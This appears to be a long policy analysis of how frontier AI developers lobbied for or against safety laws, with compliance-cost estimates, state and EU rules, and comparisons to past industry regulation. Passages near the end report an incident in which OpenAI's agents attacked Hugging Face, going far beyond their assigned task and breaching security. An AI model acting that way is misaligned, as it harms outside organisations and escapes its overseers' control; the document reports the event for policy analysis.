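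Few of these companies had any connection with mifepristone. They were protecting the value of FDA approval, which lets a company start earning back what it spent on development. A widely cited estimate from Tufts University puts the average cost of developing a new drug at $2.6 billion, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, while other estimates are closer to $1 billion. If a judge could cancel an approval after more than 20 years, investors would have to allow for that risk with every new drug.

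The motive was commercial, but it had little to do with raising rivals' costs. An unreliable approval process threatens small companies more than it threatens Pfizer, because many of them depend on a single drug. Doctors and patients also trust medicines partly because the FDA has reviewed them, which helps every company with an approved product.

The Supreme Court kept the drug available while the case continued. In June 2024 it ruled unanimously that the doctors had no legal right to sue, so it didn't decide how far judges may question the FDA's scientific conclusions. The companies got the result they wanted, but the ruling doesn't show that their arguments persuaded the court. States continued to challenge the rules that allow doctors to prescribe the drug by mail, and in 2025 the FDA began its own review of the drug's safety.

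The drug companies also had an easier position than the carmakers, because in 2023 they were supporting the federal government against private plaintiffs, while Ford and its partners were opposing the government that regulated them.

### What happened to the rules

| Rule under attack | Money spent or at stake | What companies did | Result | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercury limits of 2012 | Over $18 billion | Utilities wrote to the EPA | Limits survived, but the legal finding fell in 2020 | 2012 limits in force; 2024 tightening repealed |
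| Methane limits of 2016 | Very little for large companies | Large companies wrote letters and gave speeches | Fell in 2020; Congress restored them in 2021 | Stricter successor, with some deadlines moved to 2027 |
| HFC restrictions of 2015 | About $1.2 billion | Honeywell and Chemours went to court, then lobbied | Largely fell in 2017 | AIM Act in force |
| California car standards, 2019 | Billions in electric-car plans | Four carmakers signed a deal; others backed the government | Waiver fell in 2019, returned in 2022 | Superseded by stricter standards |
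| California car standards, 2025 | Tens of billions | Main trade group lobbied for repeal | Fell in 2025 | Blocked; states are suing |
| FDA approval of mifepristone | About $1 billion to $2.6 billion per new drug | Executives signed a letter; companies filed briefs | Survived in 2024 | Approved, but states contest prescribing by mail |

Companies defended the methane limits, the HFC restrictions and California's standards in 2019, but all three were still overturned. The utilities also failed to save the legal finding behind the mercury limits. The rules that returned came back after a change of government or, for HFCs, through a new law the companies helped pass. Patashnik and Zelizer report a similar pattern for federal spending programs, which are more likely to end when party strength in Congress differs from what it was when they began.

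### Why some companies fought and others left

Honeywell and Chemours defended their rule most persistently, and it helped them sell a product. Tesla's credits gave it a similar interest. Other carmakers also had products that emission standards favored, but most were losing money on them by 2025. Ford had spent billions on electric cars, but it didn't defend the policy once customers bought fewer than it had expected. This fits Jacobs and Weaver's point that unexpected losses can turn organized groups against a policy.

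Fear of unstable rules gave companies reason to support regulation at one time and repeal at another. In 2019 the federal rollback threatened carmakers with years of lawsuits and a likely reversal under the next Democratic president, so a deal with California offered some certainty. In 2025 Congress used the Congressional Review Act, which bars an agency from issuing a substantially similar rule unless a new law allows it, so repeal seemed likely to provide a longer-lasting national policy than California's rule did. A company that says it wants certainty may therefore support whichever policy looks likely to last.

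Customers' trust mattered most to the drug companies, whose products depend on the FDA's approval. It also mattered to the oil companies, but they could reassure worried buyers by publishing their own leak measurements. A company that can prove its own safety has less need for a rule requiring every company to do so, unless an accident at a competitor would damage the whole industry.

The last difference was whether companies had already paid to comply. Utilities defended limits that they had already installed equipment to meet, but one of their associations sued over the next round of limits. California's 2019 deal called for steady improvements that the four companies had already planned, while its later rule required a sharp increase every year. AI developers that accept a yearly audit may also turn against it if the standard rises faster than they can meet it, or if they lose any advantage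 it gave them over competitors.

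## What AI safety rules cost and which rivals they reach

A safety rule gives a leading AI developer an advantage only if it costs competitors enough to change their plans. Published estimates for reporting and testing rules on frontier models mostly fall between $100,000 and $1.5 million per company or model, while a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions. But the estimates are rough, and nobody has yet paid for an Illinois audit. Having to get approval before releasing a model could also cost far more than any paperwork.

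### Who made the estimates

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) has the most detailed figures. It estimates the cost of meeting the European Parliament's draft requirements for general-purpose models, which were the strictest under negotiation and differ from those in the final law. The Future Society, a nonprofit that wanted strict rules, concluded that the costs were negligible.

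The estimate assumed that testing a model would take five extra staff three months, or longer for larger models, at San Francisco salaries. It added the cost of an outside evaluation and a flat €360,000 for documentation and quality management. The total was about €0.8 million for a model trained with 10²⁴ operations and €1.4 million for one trained with 10²⁶, the threshold in the state laws.

The Future Society reported these costs as 1.34% and 0.07% of the investment in each model. The second percentage is small partly because the investment, almost €2 billion, included buying all the chips, which a developer can reuse for its next model. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) puts the cost of training a model with 10²⁶ operations at around $100 million. Compliance would cost about 1.5% of that, or twenty times the reported 0.07%.

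*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher estimate, that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. That estimate dates from 2021, when the EU's proposal had no separate duties for general-purpose models. It concerned individual systems for uses such as hiring or credit scoring. A quality management system costing €330,000 is a heavy burden on a company building a €2 million hiring tool, but not on one training a frontier model.

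Rinehart (2025), in *Why New York’s New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, asked several language models to read New York's bill and estimate how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. At $300 an hour, about three times what California's economists assumed for a lawyer, the first year would cost between $320,000 and $840,000. Rinehart, who works at the American Enterprise Institute and opposed the bill, used a version that still required outside audits. The final law doesn't, so it should cost less. The estimates are also language models' guesses, and the highest first-year figure is more than twice the lowest.

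The closest official figure comes from the US Commerce Department, which proposed under President Biden that frontier developers report quarterly. It expected at most 15 companies to spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the total by 15 to get 333 hours per company, though the figure would be 1,000 if there were only five companies. The US Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations objected that the department had greatly underestimated the work. The head of a cryptocurrency payments company suggested a cost of $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Rinehart also noted that a 2018 government review had found large errors in such estimates in both directions.

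A California State Assembly committee analysis described SB 53 as a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. By then, the state had given up the more expensive ideas in SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would have required yearly outside audits and safety measures before training began, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

### The cost to a leader and to a company just over the line

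The cost of the final training run for a frontier model has risen about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, according to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). The paper puts the cost of a training program in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars and cites projections of $1 billion to $3 billion per model by late 2027. The final run is only part of a developer's spending. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing power in 2024, mostly on experiments and other research.

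The table compares three possible compliance costs with the revenue of a company just over the $500 million threshold, the revenue of a company a hundred times larger, and the cost of two training runs. The $1 million figure is close to the higher estimates for written reports and ordinary testing. The larger figures are guesses at what a demanding audit or a permanent team of evaluators might add.

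| Yearly compliance bill | Share of $500 million revenue | Share of $50 billion revenue | Share of a $100 million training run | Share of a $1 billion training run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.2% | 0.002% | 1% | 0.1% |
| $5 million | 1% | 0.01% | 5% | 0.5% |
| $20 million | 4% | 0.04% | 20% | 2% |

In every row, the smaller company pays a share of its revenue a hundred times larger than the leader's. The gap is probably narrower in practice, because a leader releases more models, has more incidents to report and gives an auditor more to examine. Even so, $1 million is unlikely to affect the plans of a company with $500 million in revenue. A $20 million bill could matter if the company were close to running out of money, though for a fast-growing developer it might amount to a few weeks of growth.

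In the earlier example of five AI companies, a rule costing $20 million drove out competitors that earned $50 million a year before fixed costs. The state laws exempt companies of that size from their heavier duties, so the leader would gain in the same way only if those duties drove out a company with at least ten times as much revenue.

Penalties also affect large and small companies differently. SB 1047 would have fined developers up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. The first fine for a $1 billion training run could have reached $100 million. SB 53 instead caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, whatever the model cost, which saved the largest developers the most money.

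### The barrier that already exists

The cost of building a frontier model keeps out far more companies than the safety laws do. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, argued that the market for frontier models tends toward natural monopoly, in which one company can serve customers more cheaply than several. Most of the expense is in training the model rather than serving each additional customer, so the company with the most customers has the lowest average cost. The first companies to enter also have an advantage, and talent, data and computing power are scarce. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where models are cheaper to build.

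The frequent changes of leader that R Street described suggest that the market for leading models has not become a monopoly since 2023. But the cost of compliance relative to training still matters. A company that can raise $100 million for a training run can usually raise another $1 million for compliance, so a reporting rule does little to keep companies from competing at the frontier. The same rule would burden developers more if it applied to the cheaper models behind the frontier.

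The EU's rules come closer to doing so. The European Commission estimates that training a model at the EU's systemic-risk threshold costs tens of millions of euros. Based on The Future Society's figures, compliance for a model of that size would cost about €1 million, or roughly 3% of a €30 million training run. If an auditor or regulator demanded several times as much testing, a small European developer might train a smaller model instead.

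Vipra and Korinek also warned that large developers could lobby for rules that protect them, and that regulatory capture could become more likely as the market concentrates. But they thought a concentrated market needed more regulation, because customers who can't easily go elsewhere have little power to demand safer products. They added that companies facing less competition might spend more on safety. They proposed regulating the leading developers somewhat like public utilities while keeping the market open to newcomers.

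### How four duties would affect new competitors

Publishing documents is the easiest duty for a new company, because it can copy from its competitors' published frameworks. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU's equivalent documents go to regulators instead, which gives newcomers less to copy. The main remaining cost is doing the work that the framework describes, which a company can limit by keeping its promises modest.

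The cost of audits is harder to predict. The Illinois auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, but AI auditing has few established standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of audit. At the lowest, which matches the best current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but the top two levels aren't yet feasible.

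An Illinois audit that mainly compared a company's records with its own framework would cost far less than the deeper audits Brundage and colleagues wanted for the leading developers. In those, auditors would examine a company's security, internal use of AI and decision-making, and return after major releases or incidents. Some of the paper's contributors work for organizations that could carry out such audits, so they have both relevant experience and a commercial interest in the idea.

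The supply of auditors could matter more than the price of an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine noted that the Illinois audit duty begins in January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later. A company that passes the revenue threshold in 2029 would have 90 days to find a qualified auditor with no financial interest in it. If the leading companies had already hired most of the experts, the newcomer might have to pay more or accept a less experienced firm. Brundage and colleagues called for rapid growth in the number of auditors, which would also reduce the leading companies' advantage.

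None of the three state laws requires embedded evaluators, who would work inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. The Future Society found an Anthropic job for a research scientist in security testing with a salary of about €425,000, so ten such people would cost more than €4 million a year before computing costs. A developer with $500 million in revenue would notice the expense but might worry more about its secrets. A small laboratory may depend on one new training method, and a leak could destroy its advantage. Brundage and colleagues suggested that evaluators could see the most sensitive information only on the company's premises and under strict confidentiality agreements. Smaller companies have fewer systems to check, so they could also share evaluators or have them visit part-time.

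Approval before release would probably have the largest effect on entry, because the company has to wait. *Certified Safe* (2024) describes how it might work, using the certification of aircraft as a model:

1. Before training, the developer applies for permission and submits a timeline, an estimate of how the model's abilities will grow, and its safety and security plans.
2. During training, the regulator writes a list of requirements, and the developer proposes an experiment to meet each one.
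3. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results.
4. If the model passes, the regulator sets the conditions on which the developer may release it.

If a new company spends $100 million on a model that will be competitive for a year, a three-month review takes up a quarter of the model's useful life before it earns anything, wasting $25 million of the training cost. A leader would face the same delay but could keep selling its previous models. It would also have more past results to support its estimates, and the regulator would already know its methods. Thomas thought this kind of familiarity could speed up decisions on drugs.

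*Certified Safe* treats the cost of regulation as a serious problem but argues that requiring regulatory approval could suit frontier AI, partly because so few companies can afford to train such models. A high compute threshold would exempt everyone else. Approval could even help a small developer that passed, as it helps small biotechnology companies, because customers unfamiliar with the developer could rely on the regulator's decision. This benefit depends on quick and predictable decisions. An agency with too few experts would hurt newcomers most, even if its rules were the same for everyone.

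Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends that outside bodies decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe. It adds in a footnote that these bodies should try to spare smaller developers unnecessary compliance work. A company hoping to use safety approval against start-ups would have little reason to suggest this, although the footnote commits Anthropic to very little.

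### Which competitors the rules reach

| Competitor | State laws | EU model duties |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up building on another company's model | Usually exempt | Usually exempt |
| New laboratory with less than $500 million in revenue | Basic duties if it trains a model above 10²⁶ | All duties if its model poses systemic risk |
| Meta and xAI | Full duties once they train a model above 10²⁶ | All duties for systemic-risk models |
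| Open-weight publisher | Same thresholds as everyone else | Some exemptions for smaller models |
| Chinese developer | Same thresholds, but hard to enforce | Same thresholds if it sells in the EU |

Most AI start-ups build products on models that other companies have trained. They are more often customers of the leading developers than direct competitors, so raising their costs would also reduce the leaders' sales. Even so, a company that heavily modifies large models should track the computing power it uses. JD Supra's *California SB 53* advises companies to add up the computing used for every model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified.

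A well-funded new laboratory is a more serious threat to the leaders, and the revenue test mostly exempts it. Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, had raised about $3 billion by the spring of 2025 without selling a product. New York's law also exempts some newcomers that California and Illinois would cover. Levi and colleagues noted that it applies only to models that cost more than $100 million in computing, so an efficient developer could use more than 10²⁶ operations for less than that and have no duties under the law.

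*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by experts Governor Newsom convened, warned against general thresholds based on a developer's size because small organizations can build powerful models. California still included a revenue test in SB 53. If the leading developers had wanted the law to burden new laboratories, they would have had the most reason to oppose this test.

Meta and xAI are large enough to face the full duties, and both have been later or more reluctant to adopt the industry's safety practices. In July 2025, xAI released its Grok 4 model without a system card and published one the following month. Meta refused to sign the EU's code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the AI Act, while OpenAI, Anthropic and Google committed to it, as TechRepublic reported. Meta still has to obey the Act but must show compliance in another way.

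The laws may therefore cost Meta and xAI more than they cost Anthropic, which already had most of the necessary staff and documents. Anthropic probably gains little from this, because Meta and xAI will not stop training models or raise their prices over a few million dollars. They may care more about having to publish test results before a release or explain a serious incident to a state office. More cautious developers would gain more from a rule that slowed Meta's and xAI's releases to their own pace than from one that only raised the two companies' costs.

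The effect on companies that publish their models' weights depends heavily on what a rule requires. Writing a report costs them about as much as it costs other developers. But once other people have copied the weights, the developer can't withdraw them or easily see how they are used. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* noted that developers may lack information about how their models are used, especially open ones. A duty to monitor users or maintain safeguards after release could make it impossible to publish some models legally, however rich the developer. None of the three state laws goes that far.

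Chinese developers put pressure on prices, but American state laws can do little to restrain them. Epoch AI estimated that DeepSeek used about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train V3, the model on which R1 was based. That is 3% of the state threshold and less than a third of the EU's. Later Chinese models may cross one or both thresholds. Even then, a state attorney general would struggle to collect a fine from a company with no American assets, and the state laws would not cover an American business that downloads the weights and runs the model, because it didn't train the model.

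### Demands from buyers, insurers and investors

A company that the law exempts may still need to meet similar standards to win customers. Many American businesses won't buy cloud software without a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines the supplier's security controls. No general law requires these reports, but start-ups pay tens of thousands of dollars for them because large customers ask. AI audits could spread the same way if buyers see that the leading developers have them.

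There is little sign yet that buyers demand full frontier audits. Brundage and colleagues listed stronger incentives for audits among the remaining tasks and recommended that governments require audits when buying AI for areas such as health and defense. They also wanted governments to clarify whether ordinary business insurance may exclude harm from AI. If it could, developers would have to buy separate cover, and the insurer might require an audit first.

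Such customer requirements could raise a small competitor's costs even without legislation. They would also give the leaders a reason to support public audit rules, since those rules would set the standard that customers use. But a buyer can adjust its demands to the product, while a law has to set its thresholds in advance. A buyer might ask a new laboratory for a short security test and a leader for a full audit.

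Investors may react to a law even when its direct costs are low. A commentator told TechRepublic in August 2025 that start-ups struggled most with the AI Act because they lacked in-house lawyers, and that legal risk could drive investment out of the EU. This was one person's opinion of the whole Act, which covers much more than frontier models. A US laboratory that raises billions, however, can hire lawyers before it has any customers.

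### How much of the work continues without a law

Anthropic's experience gives some idea of which safety work a developer would continue after a repeal and which it would drop.

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, set out stricter safeguards for more dangerous models. The company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. In October 2024, Anthropic changed the policy to extend the interval between its main rounds of testing from three months to six. It had finished one round three days late and said the shorter interval led to rushed work.

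In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its general pledge to pause. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported. Under the new policy, Anthropic promises a delay in two main situations, both involving models that could greatly speed up research in fields such as AI. It will wait for a strong safety case if it is clearly ahead of everyone else, but only while it believes its lead is significant. It will also wait if all its relevant competitors have strong protections and its own are weaker. Neither promise applies when a careless competitor is close behind.

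Anthropic (2026) said that it often couldn't tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and that the federal government had done little about safety. It had introduced its existing safeguards, including filters that block help with chemical and biological weapons, "at reasonable costs", but doubted that it could put the next levels of safeguards in place alone. It said no company could yet meet the strongest security standard it had considered, which was meant to stop the best-equipped government hackers.

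Anthropic kept its cheaper and better-established practices, including a roughly yearly outside check of whether it has followed its own procedures, and promised to maintain or improve its current safeguards. Its new duties include publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months and a roadmap of safety goals, though it doesn't treat the goals as binding. In April 2026 it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the power to request outside reviews of the risk reports and to approve the reviewers, according to Anthropic's record of changes.

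The policy therefore became more detailed about reporting and less strict about stopping. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, which an employee wrote in a personal capacity, pointed out that Anthropic had always been free to revise its promises and had warned that it might do so if competitors didn't make similar ones. Those warnings made the rewrite less surprising, but they also show how little the earlier pledge could guarantee.

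The rewrite also suggests a commercial reason to support regulation other than driving competitors out of the market. Anthropic wanted to avoid pausing while its competitors continued. A law that made everyone pause would remove that disadvantage even if it cost every developer the same amount. But the law would have to cover the companies at the frontier, including new laboratories with little revenue, and Anthropic would still worry about foreign competitors the law didn't reach.

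None of the state laws imposes such a pause. Anthropic covers its legal duties in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, so it could abandon its pledge without changing the document it uses to comply with SB 53. If California repealed SB 53, Anthropic would probably continue most of its testing and reporting, and so save little. A company that had done less of this work before the law, such as xAI, could cut more.

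## What frontier developers asked for and opposed

Companies' positions on safety laws did not always match their own safety practices. OpenAI had tested its models and published the results since 2023, which should have made it fairly easy to support a law requiring both. Yet it opposed a California safety bill in 2024, and in 2025 it asked the state to excuse it from the separate rules of the next one. Elon Musk endorsed the 2024 bill, although his company xAI had done much less safety work. By the end of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were asking for stricter rules than any American state had passed. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to stop a company from training a model.

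### From licensing to SB 1047

In May 2023, Altman told a Senate subcommittee that the government should license the most capable models and withdraw the license from companies that broke safety standards. Microsoft proposed a similar system the same month. Google preferred to let existing agencies regulate AI in their own fields.

Congress had no licensing bill before it, so Altman and Microsoft risked little by making the proposals. Europe was closer to passing a law. Eight days after the hearing, Altman said in London that OpenAI might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, though he soon withdrew the threat. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft lobbied against the Act's duties for general-purpose models.

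California's SB 1047 was a harder test of the companies' support for regulation in 2024. The bill would have required audits and forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. It covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, so few start-ups would have had to comply.

OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that Congress should set such rules and that the bill could drive companies out of the state. Google registered its position as "oppose unless amended", and Meta registered concerns. Anthropic first asked for changes, mainly that the state shouldn't be able to penalize a developer before any harm had occurred. Lawmakers accepted many of them. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, then wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that Anthropic wasn't certain. Elon Musk said California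 should probably pass it. Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

Anthropic was the first of these companies to publish a safety policy, but it opposed having a state agency judge whether the policy was good enough. Its objection is hard to explain as an attempt to burden smaller competitors, since weaker enforcement would have helped them too.

### The narrower laws of 2025

By March 2025, with President Trump back in office, the leading companies had stopped "begging for regulation" (Axios, 2025) and were talking instead about growth and beating China.

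California's next bill, SB 53, was milder than SB 1047. Villpress' *Anthropic endorses California's AI safety bill, SB 53* reports that lawmakers weakened the bill further in early September 2025 by removing a requirement to hire outside auditors, and that technology companies had fought such audits before. Anthropic endorsed the bill that month. Meta called it a step in the right direction after the legislature passed it.

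OpenAI made a different request in an August letter to Newsom, asking California to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already committed to the code and had a federal agreement. The request resembles one of the signs of a bootlegger that Yandle described, a rule that accepts whatever a company already has. It would have helped Meta less, because Meta had just refused to sign the code. But it would also have saved OpenAI from following two sets of rules, which may have been its only aim.

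New York's legislature passed a stricter bill in June 2025. The first version of the RAISE Act prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) noted that it also had an audit requirement similar to the later one in Illinois. Trade groups that represented Google, Meta and Microsoft opposed the bill. Jack Clark of Anthropic complained that the bill's fines could hurt smaller companies, which is the opposite of what a company trying to raise its rivals' costs would be expected to say. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the law in December, after Governor Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's.

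The EU's code of practice has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed all of it in the summer of 2025. Meta refused, arguing that the code went beyond the AI Act and created legal uncertainty. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which covered the work it had been slowest to do. It objected to the rest, especially the copyright rules.

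### OpenAI and Anthropic support audits in Illinois

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic backed opposing bills in Illinois, as Munis (2026) reported in Fortune. OpenAI backed SB 3444, which would have shielded developers from liability for some catastrophes. A month later, both companies testified for SB 315, which included the yearly audit that California had dropped.

The state Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 and the House by 110 to 0. The opposition came from other parts of the industry. CBS News' *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark artificial intelligence accountability bill* quoted TechNet, a technology trade group, objecting that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Shaw Local's *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (2026) quoted the head of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies,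 who called audits an "expensive requirement" for companies with few or no lawyers. Such a company would be far below the $500 million revenue threshold and wouldn't need an audit, but he may have feared that later laws would lower the threshold.

Lawmakers made the bill easier for the large companies to accept. According to CBS News, amendments addressing concerns from Anthropic and others clarified who could be an auditor, what an audit should include and how to protect confidential information. Lawmakers also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and specified that private citizens couldn't sue under the law.

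In an opinion article in the Daily Herald, OpenAI praised the audits as a more rigorous form of accountability and said it appreciated the chance to work with lawmakers on the bill. OpenAI didn't mention that it writes the framework the auditor will hold it to.

The table shows the companies' positions before each measure became final, except where noted. A dash means the company has no well-documented position of its own.

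| Measure | Strictest duty | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (2024, vetoed) | **No release if the risk is unreasonable** | Opposed | Asked for changes, then cautiously favorable | Opposed unless amended | Raised concerns | Musk in favor | – |
| SB 53 (2025) | **Follow one's own published framework** | Asked to comply through other agreements | Endorsed | – | Mild praise after passage | – | – |
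| RAISE Act, first version (2025) | **No release if the risk is unreasonable** | Supported the amended law | Criticized, then supported the amended law | Opposed through trade groups | Opposed through trade groups | – | Opposed through a trade group |
| SB 315 (2026) | **Yearly outside audit** | Supported | Supported | – | – | – | – |
| SB 813 and AB 1405 (2026) | **Independence rules for AI auditors** | Endorsed on the day of signing | – | – | – | – | – |
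| EU code of practice (2025) | **Assess and reduce systemic risks** | Signed | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed the safety chapter only | Signed |

OpenAI has since described its record more generously. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (September 2026), Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, listed SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws the company "has supported". OpenAI's support for SB 53 came after the bill had passed.

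### The calls for national rules in 2026

OpenAI was already asking for binding federal rules more than a month before its best-known safety incident, in which its agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In its policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) asked Congress to require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body that tests AI models, to evaluate the most capable ones.

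Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had made their own proposals by July. All three wanted outside tests and a body that could restrict access to dangerous models. Clark called Hassabis's plan "excellent", and The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing* reported that Musk thought it "a good starting point". The plan was easy for competitors to praise because industry would fund the body and reviews would be voluntary at first.

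On 9 September, Lehane wrote that voluntary commitments were no longer enough and urged Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned in December. He wanted common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity and incident reports. He also said that development might have to slow or stop if safety work couldn't keep up. NDTV's *In Shift, OpenAI Calls For US Regulations On Most Powerful AI Models* called this a reversal. Given the June agenda, OpenAI had changed its position more on what it would accept from the states.

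OpenAI endorsed four California bills that day, some of which it had previously lobbied against. SB 813 sets up a process for approving independent organizations to assess AI risks, and AB 1405 regulates AI auditors. AB 1864 concerned companies that make synthetic DNA, and SB 1119 concerned chatbots for children. Lehane said only SB 1119 would impose major new duties on OpenAI. All four bills had already passed the legislature, and Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 the same day, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. The endorsements therefore came too late to affect the legislature's votes and probably had little effect on the governor.

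One request in Lehane's post would have bound OpenAI in an embarrassing situation, the attack on Hugging Face. He wanted companies to be required to notify any organization whose security their models had breached, if the models then reached protected systems or confidential information.

### Amodei's two essays

Three days later, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. As The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* summarized it, he proposed three steps:

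1. Every frontier company would give a permanent team of outside evaluators roughly the same access as employees.
2. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress.
3. Their governments would seek similar agreements with other countries, including China.

Amodei said he changed his position because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors and because the Hugging Face attack had shown that agents could go far beyond their assigned task. He thought slowing down for a year or two could give researchers enough time to greatly reduce the danger. Anthropic committed to the first step on its own, and OpenAI soon did the same.

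Economic and safety motives are hardest to separate in the second step. Amodei acknowledged that some forms of coordination were legally difficult and needed government support. Competitors who agree to develop products more slowly may violate antitrust law, because customers usually lose when companies restrict what they supply. A government could make such an agreement legal and enforce it against companies that would rather compete. Stigler would have recognized this as something an industry can get only from the state, but a company would also need it if it sincerely wanted everyone to slow down.

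Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, turned the argument into an outline for legislation on 30 November. Two news accounts, Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, and Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), described its five principles:

- **Risk assessments.** A developer would assess a new frontier model when it began training or internal use, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
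- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed organizations would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, and also training or use inside the company, through a defined procedure.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to admit them.
- **A speed limit on self-improvement.** A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. The regulator could extend the wait.
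- **Pacing the frontier.** A model that reached a certain level of capability would have to meet matching safety and security standards. If it didn't, the government could stop its training or deployment.

Amodei also wrote that obeying these rules shouldn't protect a company from liability if it had failed to take reasonable care. This position is stricter than the one OpenAI took in April when it supported SB 3444, and it means giving up one of the main favors a company might want in return for accepting regulation.

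Anthropic has applied some of these measures to itself. According to Mynavi News, it moved the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and it may wait longer if its security isn't ready. It also plans to transfer more than 100 technical employees to safety and related work, on top of the dozens it has already moved. It waits 14 days before letting a new model help improve the next one, but it wants the law to require a wait four to six times as long.

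Anthropic also kept selling new models, releasing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian report *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026). The AI newsletter thezvi argued that embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI were getting less access than employees, partly because both companies wanted to protect their intellectual property. If even companies that volunteered to host evaluators limit what they can access, a law would need to define the required access precisely.

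Some safety researchers thought the essay asked for too little. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI told TechCrunch, as Common Dreams reported, that a 60- to 90-day wait would still let AI progress accelerate dramatically. Charlie Bullock of LawAI agreed with many of the proposals but doubted Anthropic would lobby for them, because the only federal bill it had promoted was an industry draft that lacked these protections.

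### The White House Accord

The companies had meanwhile accepted much weaker commitments. On 29 September, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which is Trump's preferred term for AI. Each company promised to monitor its models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor or evaluator, and have independent directors oversee the results, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

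The Accord creates no legal duties. Business Standard's *US AI accord* pointed out that the Accord lets each company choose its auditor and doesn't prescribe a testing method. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an instruction to press ahead and "police yourselves".

Meta had refused to sign the EU's code but signed the Accord, which suggests that it objected more to the risk of enforcement than to outside checks. The Accord added little for Anthropic and OpenAI, since Illinois would require them to hire an auditor from 2028 anyway.

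### Lobbying and campaign money

OpenAI and Anthropic each reported spending about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, up from $1.8 million and $0.7 million respectively in 2024. Meta spent about $26 million, though it lobbied on many subjects besides AI. Anthropic's spending grew fastest, but the reports don't show which side a company took.

Campaign groups state their aims more openly. A super PAC is a political group that may raise and spend unlimited money if it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. The amounts below are from before most of the 2026 campaign.

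| Group | Main backers | Amount | Aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife; the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz | $125 million raised or pledged by the end of 2025 | Elect candidates who favor light national rules |
| American Technology Excellence Project and Meta's California group | Meta | About $65 million | Elect state politicians friendly to the AI industry |
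| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million in February 2026 | Elect candidates who favor AI safeguards |

Leading the Future chose Alex Bores, who had sponsored the RAISE Act in New York's Assembly, as its first target when he ran for Congress. Public First Action's network spent money to support him. The Brockmans donated their own money to Leading the Future, not OpenAI's, so the donations don't prove what the company wanted. But OpenAI's president was funding a campaign against the law's sponsor while the company supported the law.

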